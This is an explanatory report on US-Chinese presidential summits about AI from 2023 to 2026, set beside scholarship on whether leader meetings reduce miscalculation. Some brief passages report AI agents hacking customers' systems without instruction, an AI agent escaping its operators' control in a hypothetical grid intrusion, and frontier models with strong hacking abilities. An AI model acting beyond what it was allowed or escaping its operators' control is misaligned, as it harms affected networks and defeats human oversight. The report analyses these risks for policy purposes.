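# Talks between US and Chinese leaders on AI and technology: what each side seeks and whether summits reduce miscalculation

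## What are leader-level talks, and how did AI get onto their agenda?

Leader-level talks are meetings or calls between the presidents of the United States and China, rather than between their ministers or officials. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of these talks in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss the technology's risks. Donald Trump, who returned to the White House in January 2025, met Xi three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

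Officials often justify such meetings as a way to avoid miscalculation, in which one side takes a harmful step because it misjudges the other's intentions, resolve or capabilities. In May 2024 a senior US official told reporters that intense competition "requires intense diplomacy to reduce the risk of miscalculation", and that this was particularly true of AI, according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024). Even some former US officials are sceptical of official dialogue on AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank that favours such dialogue, calls the scepticism appropriate.

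The two countries' presidents have met in person seven times since late 2022, and Trump expects an eighth meeting in mid-December 2026.

| Date | Place | Presidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2022 | Bali, Indonesia | Biden and Xi | They discuss principles for the relationship on the sidelines of the G20 |
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | They agree to hold government talks on AI and to reopen military channels |
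| 16 November 2024 | Lima, Peru | Biden and Xi | They affirm human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| 30 October 2025 | Busan, South Korea | Trump and Xi | They agree a trade truce |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | They agree to launch a government dialogue on AI |
| 24 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | The AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents take shape |
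| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen, China | Trump and Xi | They agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship |
| 14–15 December 2026 (expected) | Miami, Florida | Trump and Xi | Trump says they will meet at the G20 |

The news about Miami comes mainly from Trump. He said in a speech in Florida that Xi would attend the G20 (Interfax, *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*, 5 December 2026), and he told Fox News that the two would meet there (Kolinichenko, *Трамп*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had already discussed the visit by phone on 12 November (Varela, *Xi Jinping asistirá en diciembre a la Cumbre del G20 en Miami*). Beijing can be slow to confirm such plans in public. In September, its foreign ministry confirmed Xi's trip to Washington on the Monday of the week he arrived (AFP, *China confirms Xi to visit US this week for Trump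 talks*, 2026).

### How a summit is made

Officials do much of the work before the presidents meet. In 2026 the main negotiators have been Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's top trade negotiator. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that they met in New York on 20 September, four days before the Washington summit, and spent the session on trade and AI. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting would lay the groundwork for the summit. Under Biden, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his staff had handled AI. The change matters because the officials who prepare the AI part of a summit are now also bargaining over tariffs.

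Preparatory talks exist largely to produce deliverables, the concrete results that leaders announce at a summit. A deliverable may be as modest as a working group or a promise of further talks. The schedule adds pressure to produce results. Ryan Hass, a former US official who helped run an earlier state visit by Xi, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that Trump and Xi knew in May that they would meet again in September, and that by announcing AI talks they created an expectation of some progress by then.

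AI shares limited time at the meeting itself with other subjects. The September agenda was also expected to include trade, investment, the war with Iran and Taiwan, according to CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), a collection of analysis from another Washington think tank. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi fitted their bilateral meeting around a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders and a meeting of more than an hour with Vladimir Putin. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) described the meeting with Putin as one that could be either a turning point or a forgotten photo opportunity. Ceremony also takes time. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug, while the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved.

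Afterwards each government publishes its own account, called a readout. The two readouts often differ, so finding out what the presidents agreed means comparing them and checking who each statement is attributed to. The Chinese readout of Shenzhen, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes to Xi a line on guarding against the safety risks of AI and keeping it under human control. It gives no reply from Trump, so the line shows China's position but is rather weak evidence of an agreement. The two governments' accounts differed even more after the Beijing summit in May. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to launch an AI dialogue. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and Trump and Bessent had only spoken of the dialogue in television interviews, according to the newsletter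 Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

### Presidents, officials and experts

Presidents seldom settle technical questions themselves. They instruct their governments to take a matter up, and officials then meet in what diplomats call Track I, or official, talks. These officials are cautious because they speak for their governments and can commit them.

Unofficial talks, known as Track II, bring together scholars and former officials who cannot make commitments for their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, who takes part on the American side, told Brookings that the dialogue is useful for testing ideas that governments can walk away from with "total deniability", and that serving officials have no time to study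 every issue at length. He said the exchange rests on mutual interest, with little trust on either side. A similar group met in Thailand at about the time of the first official AI talks in 2024, and DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described its discussions as deeper than the official ones.

Ideas seem to move between these levels, though this is hard to prove in any given case. In May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings dialogue, called for ways to communicate about AI-related incidents, according to the newsletter AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Four months later the two governments agreed on an incident channel, though officials may well have reached the idea on their own.

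### Why AI became a matter for presidents

US and Chinese leaders had discussed technology before AI came up. Barack Obama raised hacking and the theft of intellectual property with Xi at Sunnylands, California, in 2013. AI is a broader subject, and several separate worries put it on the presidents' agenda.

One concern is that armed forces that rely on AI might escalate a crisis that neither government wanted, and nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, pointed out in 2024 that the United States had pledged two years earlier to keep a human in the loop for the use of nuclear weapons and that China's military had made no such pledge (quoted in Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

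Cyberattacks became the most pressing concern in 2026. In April the US company Anthropic released Mythos, a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level yet built) whose hacking abilities went beyond anything seen before. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Mythos increased concern at high levels in both countries. Bessent warned that AI could be used against American banks on a large scale, and the Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon. The two governments share an interest here because criminals or terrorists could use either country's models against both.

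Another risk is loss of control, where an AI system acts in ways that its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned in May 2026 that this could cause trouble in fields from nuclear security to finance. Xiao also argued that the other side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. AI Safety China summarised both arguments.

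Economic competition, however, discourages limits on AI. Both governments regard AI as crucial to growth and security, as Associated Press' *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024) observed, and each wants to lead. Asked after the Beijing summit whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump said they had talked about it, and that it was "a little hard" to propose limits while competing. He also said he wanted some guardrails. This ambivalence dates from the presidents' first discussion of AI.

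### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli Estate, a country house about 40 km south of San Francisco. They had last met in Bali a year earlier. The two sides resumed high-level military communication, including calls between theatre commanders, and set up cooperation against illegal drugs. These results were larger than what the meeting produced on AI.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) mentions AI in only one sentence, reporting that the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the same item in a separate announcement, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

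*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), the full readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions AI several times, always as an area for cooperation alongside subjects such as climate change and counternarcotics. It never connects AI with risk or safety. It also includes a long complaint from Xi about US export controls (legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, here mainly advanced chips), which he described as an attempt to contain China's development. In the American readout, Biden in effect replies that the United States will keep preventing its advanced technologies from being used against its own security.

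The presidents had agreed to talk about AI, but their governments had no shared public description of what the talks were for. Neither readout gave a date, an agenda or the rank of the attendees.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Woodside. American officials told reporters beforehand that the talks would cover risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems, and were not meant to produce particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024).

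Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included officials from the Department of Commerce. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

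The American side said AI could benefit developing countries only if systems were safe, secure and trustworthy, and raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules on AI and objected to US restrictions on China's AI sector, as CGTN reported in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Both sides accepted that AI brings risks as well as opportunities and called the exchange constructive, but they issued no joint statement.

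Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that Washington brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also calls it a mismatch, and adds that the meeting focused on military applications. That is doubtful, because neither government's account mentions military AI or lists anyone from a defence ministry among the participants.

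Geopolitechs gives a more charitable account, which probably explains the cause better. It describes Geneva as "setting up the table" and suggests that Beijing treated AI much as it had treated climate, as an area of cooperation that could steady the whole relationship. If so, a department responsible for relations with the United States was a natural choice to lead. Each government sent people suited to the kind of meeting it thought the leaders had agreed to at Woodside.

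No second round followed under Biden. In August 2024 Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time" (Xinhua, 2024) but set no date. The presidents did affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons in Lima that November. AI Safety China credits the Geneva talks with that result. If that is right, the talks achieved more than Hass suggests.

Trump's return then changed Washington's priorities. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, had warned within days of Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend AI talks. The new administration did not formally suspend them, but it showed little enthusiasm for a safety dialogue, and dealings over AI centred on chips and export controls. The lapse had begun under Biden, whose team did not arrange another session in the eight months it had left after Geneva. Neither side had much reason to hurry, because Washington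 had not obtained the technical discussion it wanted and Beijing had won no relief from the controls.

The gap lasted two years. In May 2026, a month after the release of Mythos, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart talks. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but Chow reported that the governments had announced few details by mid-July. They needed until September, and another summit, to set up the dialogue.

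## How can a meeting between two leaders prevent a miscalculation?

Political scientists trace the miscalculations that lead to war partly to secrecy and bluffing, and partly to fear and habits of mind. Talks between presidents help with some of these causes much more than with others.

### Why leaders misjudge each other

War is destructive and expensive, so two governments in a dispute should prefer almost any settlement that gives each what it expects to get by fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons they may fail to reach one. One is that leaders have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. They know more than their opponents about their own forces and willingness to fight, and may exaggerate their strength or resolve to win a better deal, or conceal it to keep a military advantage.

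In Fearon's model, state A takes a share of a disputed good, and state B then either accepts the loss or goes to war. Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would do B harm worth a share c of the good. B will then accept losing any share up to p + c. If p is 0.5 and c is 0.2, A can take 70% without a war. But A does not know c. If c is only 0.1, B will fight over anything above 60%, so taking 70% starts a war. Fearon shows that A will often accept some risk of war, because taking less gives up gains whenever B would have accepted more.

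His main historical example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly Germany backed Austria, so the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when backing down had become much harder.

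Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which two governments may understand each other and still fight because one of them would have reason to break any bargain later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the greater danger as one state approaches a decisive lead in AI. If so, better information alone would not remove that danger.

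Fear can also set cautious governments against each other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how measures that make one state safer often make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Similarly, a government can use AI systems that find software flaws to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does, while a more vulnerable one may act on the first ambiguous sign.

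People are most likely to misread ambiguous signs. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis argued that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is unclear. *Jervis hypotheses on misperception*, a set of study notes on the article, adds that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. These tendencies would lead a government to think that another state's leaders had ordered what a malfunctioning AI agent did. Jervis (1988) later pointed out that misperception can also make a dangerous policy look safe.

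Some conflicts, however, involve no misunderstanding. When two governments want incompatible things, a frank meeting will only make that clearer. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis surprised admirers of his earlier work by eventually concluding that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War.

### Exchanging information

The simplest use of a summit is for leaders to ask each other what they would do. Fearon argues that German leaders in 1914 did not just ask Britain and Russia this because they could not have trusted the answers. If a state risks nothing by making a statement, it will say whatever leads its rival to demand the least, and the rival, knowing this, will make the same demand whatever it hears.

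Whether a meeting prevents a miscalculation depends heavily on the kind of information it provides. In a hypothetical case, an intrusion traced to one country shuts down part of another country's power grid. The victim puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 0.4 and the chance that an AI agent escaped its operators' control at 0.6. It will retaliate if it puts the chance of a deliberate attack above 0.3. This threshold means it considers leaving a real attack unanswered more than twice as bad as striking an innocent government.

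The other president then denies responsibility. Suppose 80% of guilty governments would issue such a denial, and 95% of innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, the victim's belief in an attack becomes

(0.4 × 0.80) / (0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.32 / 0.89 ≈ 0.36

and it retaliates anyway. Now suppose the denial comes with evidence that the victim's experts can check, such as records of what the agent did. Only 10% of guilty governments could produce convincing evidence, against 95% of innocent ones. The same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.61, or about 0.07, and the victim holds back.

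| What the victim receives | Sent by guilty governments | Sent by innocent governments | Belief in an attack | Retaliates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.40 | Yes |
| A bare denial | 80% | 95% | 0.36 | Yes |
| A denial with checkable evidence | 10% | 95% | 0.07 | No |
| No evidence, after asking for it | 90% | 5% | 0.92 | Yes |

The message's effect depends on how hard it is for a guilty government to send. With these numbers, a message that 95% of innocent governments can send prevents retaliation only if fewer than about 61% of guilty ones can send it too. Asking for proof also makes an innocent government that kept poor records look almost certainly guilty, as the last row shows.

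At a meeting, two leaders can agree what evidence each side would accept after an incident and who would deliver it, although they cannot examine computer logs themselves. Agreement may be easier on AI because a government that has lost control of an AI agent usually wants the other side to know the truth. But governments have a stronger incentive to mislead when the information would reveal a weakness, as records of a failed AI system might.

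Fearon accepts that statements with no direct penalty for lying can become somewhat more credible when two sides deal with each other repeatedly, because a liar risks losing a reputation for honesty. Trump and Xi have some reason to protect theirs, with three meetings in 2026 and a fourth expected in December. But such a reputation has to come from similar situations, and a leader's honesty about tariffs may be little evidence of his honesty in a cyber crisis.

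### Sending costly signals

A costly signal is more credible than a bare denial because a bluffing government would not want to send it. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making it politically damaging at home to back down. These mostly show a willingness to fight, and they can make war more likely because a signal of resolve often works by creating a real risk of war.

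At a summit, leaders more often want to show that they do not intend to attack. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) describes an action as costly if it uses up significant resources that a state cannot recover, or severely limits what the state can do later. Withdrawing an army from a foreign war qualifies. In AI, letting foreign inspectors test a frontier model would probably qualify, while a statement in a summit readout that safety is important would not. A public promise falls in between, because a president who breaks it may incur an audience cost, although it is less clear how far such costs constrain a Chinese leader.

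The meeting itself is weak evidence of good intentions, because leaders gain from it. Malis and Smith (2020) studied American diplomatic visits from 1960 to 2013 and found that a meeting with the US president sharply reduced the other leader's risk of losing office. A leader who expects that benefit has reason to attend whether or not he plans to cooperate. (The result covers foreign leaders in general, and Xi's hold on office may depend much less on American attention.)

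A costly signal can also fail when the officials receiving it already distrust the sender. Yarhi-Milo argues that such officials tend to dismiss a concession as a trick or a sign of economic trouble. The signal then works mainly on officials who were already partly persuaded.

### Forming personal impressions

Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, draws on neuroscience to argue that people who meet in person learn things about each other's intentions that they could not learn from a letter, and that this makes cooperation more likely. Many scholars of signalling disagree and dismiss conversation between leaders as uninformative. In a later book, Holmes adds that leaders can also detect hostile intentions in person. Holmes and Wheeler (2026), in *Interpersonal Diplomacy*, extend the idea to nuclear crises, arguing that shared attention and physical presence can create bonds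 that change how adversaries deal with each other.

Hall and Yarhi-Milo, in *The Personal Touch*, found that leaders treat their impressions of a counterpart as credible evidence of sincerity. Yarhi-Milo later examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, covering how Britain viewed Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations viewed the Soviet Union. Leaders gave great weight to vivid information, above all from their own meetings, while intelligence agencies relied mainly on counts of weapons.

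That work explains what leaders believe, but Yarhi-Milo deliberately left open whether they were right, so it cannot show that meetings make their judgements more accurate. In an interview with Debenedetti (2016, *Q&A*), she called the method "highly biased" and recalled George W. Bush's claim to have looked Vladimir Putin in the eye and seen his soul. Other sceptics object more simply that leaders lie, change their minds and leave office, as William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy* reports.

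Trust between enemies also seems to be rare. Nicholas Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* set out conditions under which leaders come to trust each other, starting with a willingness to consider that the rival may be acting out of fear. Reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-4* found those conditions extraordinarily demanding and noted that only one of his three cases ended in trust and agreement.

Even a little trust could change the outcome of the invented cyber incident. If earlier meetings had lowered the victim's initial suspicion from 0.4 to one third, a bare denial would bring it to just under 0.30, low enough to prevent retaliation. If that trust were misplaced, the same denial would let a real attack go unanswered.

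### Giving orders and setting deadlines

Officials may avoid contact with a rival because it is risky and brings them few rewards, but a president can order them to cooperate. Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, describe this as one purpose of a summit: even if the leaders settle nothing themselves, their staffs learn from the meeting which matters to resolve. This could reduce miscalculation long after the summit if officials learn whom to call and what procedures the other side follows.

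A president can order officials to hold talks, but they may still disagree about the purpose, as they did in the 2024 AI talks. Agencies also keep their own view of the adversary, as US intelligence agencies did under Reagan. And officials give an order less priority when the president who gave it turns to other matters.

Scheduling a summit helps with that last difficulty. Former diplomats call summits "action-forcing events" because officials who could otherwise keep arguing must have something ready for their leaders to sign by a fixed date. The US-China AI dialogue fits this pattern, since it took shape only at the September summit.

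However, officials working to a summit deadline settle for what they can finish in time, and in AI that is more likely to be a general principle than a tested procedure for exchanging evidence. Negotiators may also hold back concessions so that their president can offer them in person. If an announcement leaves each side with a different idea of what the other has promised, it could cause another misunderstanding.

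### Vienna, Geneva and Reykjavik

Some Cold War summits seem to have helped, but one in Vienna in June 1961 went badly wrong. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev met there during a dispute between their countries over Berlin. In the usual account, which Druckman and Wallensteen repeat with some caution, an inexperienced Kennedy lost a test of will. Kennedy warned Khrushchev about the danger of miscalculation, and Khrushchev took offence at the word.

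Historians often argue that Khrushchev left the 1961 Vienna summit believing Kennedy would give way under pressure, while Kennedy left fearing that Khrushchev might fight over Berlin. Both seem to have been wrong. Kennedy insisted on the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba the next year, and Khrushchev never carried out his threat to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany. It is uncertain how much the summit contributed to the missile crisis, since Khrushchev had other reasons to put missiles in Cuba. Still, Vienna is the clearest example of how personal impressions can mislead, because both leaders seem to have drawn the wrong conclusions from each other's manner.

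Ronald Reagan's memoir suggests that US-Soviet relations changed gradually after he first met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, although many accounts treat that meeting as the turning point. Reagan had met Gorbachev twice by the spring of 1987, but wrote of the changes in the Soviet Union at that time that "we still didn't know what it was". According to Yarhi-Milo, two events in 1988 persuaded him and his secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet intentions had changed. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, term limits and an independent judiciary. Both of these costly signals came outside summits.

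The meetings probably affected how Reagan interpreted Soviet actions. He repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev as a reason for believing him, and described "something very close to a friendship" between them. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until 1987, saw the same actions and did not change his mind. This may be partly because he had spent much less time with Soviet leaders, but he had also started out more hostile to Moscow. The intelligence agencies did not revise their view of Soviet goals until 1989.

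Reagan also used private contact to tell Gorbachev what would convince him. He gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and some of them began to receive exit permits. Moscow gave up little by doing this, but it impressed Reagan because he had asked personally and could check the result. Meetings may be especially useful for letting each leader say what proof he would accept.

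The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 shows that a failed meeting can still lead to an agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev met mostly without their officials and discussed far deeper cuts in nuclear weapons than their governments had prepared. They could not agree on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for missile defences, and left without an agreement. Observers called it a missed historic chance. Officials then worked on the details, and in December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating their land-based short- and medium-range missiles. Druckman and Wallensteen treat this as a case of a summit forcing action, although it worked much more by giving officials a goal than by setting them a deadline. It also depended on leaders who were ready to go further than their own governments.

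### Do countries whose leaders meet fight less?

A few well-known summits cannot show what usually happens, so Druckman and Wallensteen collected just over 100 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014. They compared the number of meetings each year with the number of wars either country was fighting. After the Cold War, years with more summits also had more wars, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.80. The correlations were about as strong for wars before the meetings as for wars after them. They concluded that wars prompt summits but that summits do not reduce the number of wars.

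The study is less discouraging about miscalculation than it sounds, because it counts any war that either power fought anywhere, such as the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The two powers never fought each other, so a summit that prevented a direct clash would not show up in the data. Druckman and Wallensteen also found weaker correlations a year later, which might reflect a delayed calming effect or just the passing of time.

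Other studies find modest benefits, or effects on something else:

- *The political and economic consequences of the summit diplomatic activity*, a dissertation on American presidents, found that summits had a small positive effect on relations with the other country.
- Kodila-Tedika and Khalifa (2021), in *Official Visits and Conflict*, linked more high-level visits to and from the United States between 1960 and 2017 with more conflict inside the other country, especially in democracies. They suggest that rebels come to see the government as an American puppet, which has little bearing on a crisis between two great powers.
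- *Leader similarity and international conflict* found that leaders with similar backgrounds had significantly fewer militarised disputes between 1946 and 2004. It measured what the leaders had in common, and did not test whether meeting each other helped.
- fp21's *Does UNGA Matter* describes a study of 86 visits by 15 leaders, which raised the visitor's approval in the host country by 2.3 percentage points on average. That is a reason for leaders to travel even if visits do nothing for peace.

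All research of this kind has a selection problem, because leaders choose when to meet. Summits will look more effective than they are if leaders meet when relations are already improving, and useless or even harmful if they meet because a crisis threatens. Malis and Smith note that a small minority of the visits they studied fell in the same year as a militarised dispute, which could mean that visits prevent disputes or that leaders stay at home during them.

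*Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (Malis, 2021) avoids this problem for ambassadors by using the State Department's normal three-year rotation. An appointment made three years ago makes a departure this year about 25 percentage points more likely, for reasons that have little to do with current relations. From data covering 1960 to 2014, Malis estimated that losing an ambassador raises the chance of a new militarised dispute with that country by 2.2 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.1 points. A simple comparison that ignores the rotation gives only 0.9 points, perhaps because governments avoid leaving a post empty where it would do the most damage.

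This is the best evidence here that diplomacy itself reduces conflict, but it concerns the officials who manage a relationship every day, and no comparable rota decides when presidents meet. *When Heads of Government and State (HOGS) Fly* (2025) introduced the first global dataset of leaders' foreign visits because researchers had paid little attention to them. More data will not remove the selection problem, though. Trump and Xi agreed their trade truce in Busan in October 2025, and met again in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. If relations stay calmer than before the truce, researchers will struggle to tell how much the meetings contributed.

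## What does the United States want from the talks?

In its meetings with Xi, the Trump administration has worked harder for trade gains than for protection against an AI crisis. On AI, it wants warning of serious incidents and some exchange of safety methods, but it will not accept limits that might cause American companies to lose their lead.

### What Washington has asked for

The results that the White House publicizes, and those it pursues afterwards, are better evidence of its priorities than speeches, because officials choose their words to suit an audience.

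By that measure, economic gains come first. After the Busan meeting, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed Chinese commitments to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, lift export controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. After the Beijing summit, its *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the results as gains for workers, farmers and industry. They included Chinese promises to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm products a year through 2028, according to Andrew Harding's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than a dozen chief executives joined Trump in Beijing, but Harding judged that only Boeing and the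 farm companies were winners. In Washington, the presidents agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, as Parks reported in *US and China make deal cutting tariffs on $30 billion* (2026).

American officials also press China to keep its commitments. The day before the Washington summit, Bessent said China was behind on its farm purchases other than soybeans, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). In early November, Greer urged He Lifeng to take "concrete actions" on farm goods and rare earths. AI has had less attention. Harding (2026) wrote in *Xi Comes to Washington* that it was not a major focus in Beijing, and he considered Iran the administration's main national security concern.

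Bessent's statements suggest that keeping the US lead in AI comes first. In May he called it "of utmost importance" (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In June he described China getting ahead as the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). About two weeks before Xi came to Washington, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). Xi cannot grant that lead at a summit, but the goal of keeping it limits what American negotiators may offer, and so far they have stayed within that limit.

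The evidence that Washington wants to avoid an AI-related crisis is also fairly good, because it has reached agreements with Beijing toward that aim. The September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but the governments agreed on the incident channel and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The administration has a practical reason to want the channel. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents hacked into customers' systems without being told to, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network this way, Washington would have to try to prove that it had not ordered an attack.

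The United States has made less progress on limiting misuse and cyberattacks. Bessent said in May that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, but in November he spoke more generally of shared risks. The administration has also been cautious about confronting Beijing over hacking. In July, Trump released intelligence containing allegations that China and other adversaries had compromised the data of 220 million American voters. Beijing denied the allegations. By September, Harding noted, the administration had announced no specific penalty.

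Protecting intellectual property comes last. Harding cites intellectual property theft, industrial espionage and chip smuggling as reasons to distrust Beijing. His list of the Beijing summit's results includes no commitment on intellectual property, although Obama raised the issue with Xi as early as 2013.

The Biden administration had a narrower purpose in Geneva, where its officials concentrated on AI's risks and China's misuse of it.

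### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the administration's fullest public case for the AI talks nine days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. He spoke in New York at a gala of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries.

Most of the speech was about trade. Bessent said the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", meaning to depend less on China without cutting economic ties. He wanted the United States to produce more of what it consumes and China to consume more of what it produces. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text the Treasury released, devotes only one of its nine paragraphs mainly to AI. The Associated Press report, Sedensky's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026), does not mention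 AI.

The passage on AI was short but fairly specific. Bessent said the new dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He named one thing the governments had already agreed on, the channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and two things he expected them to do.

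One US aim was to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. At home, the administration leaves such testing to the companies. An executive order that Trump signed in June asks developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, but developers can decline. American officials could therefore explain their methods to Beijing without promising that any company will use them. Bessent did not suggest that either government would block a model that failed a test.

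The other was to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This sounds broader than the promise on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima, because it covers the technology as a whole. It is also much vaguer, since Bessent did not say which decisions people must make themselves. That vagueness may have made the phrase appealing to both sides. Xi had used similar words in Washington.

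Bessent also warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries, whose interests would not always coincide. He was telling Beijing not to expect the dialogue to soften the competition, and probably also reassuring Americans who suspect that talks lead to concessions. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue he described involved no commitment to slow AI development. He left room for the dialogue to grow, saying that advances in AI would require "new areas of risk management".

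The speech is limited evidence of what Washington wants, because Bessent gave up nothing by speaking warmly of risk reduction to an audience that favours engagement. But his account matches what the governments had agreed in September, which makes it more credible than a new promise would have been.

### Talks without rules

Trump has been much less enthusiastic. On the morning of the Washington summit, he posted that AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence" or SI, would be a big topic, but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's public remarks later that day do not support this. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted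 as a sign of some openness to boundaries.

Five days later, after the governments had announced the incident channel, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. He argued that doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. "We're leading now over China and everyone else," he said, and he wanted to keep that lead.

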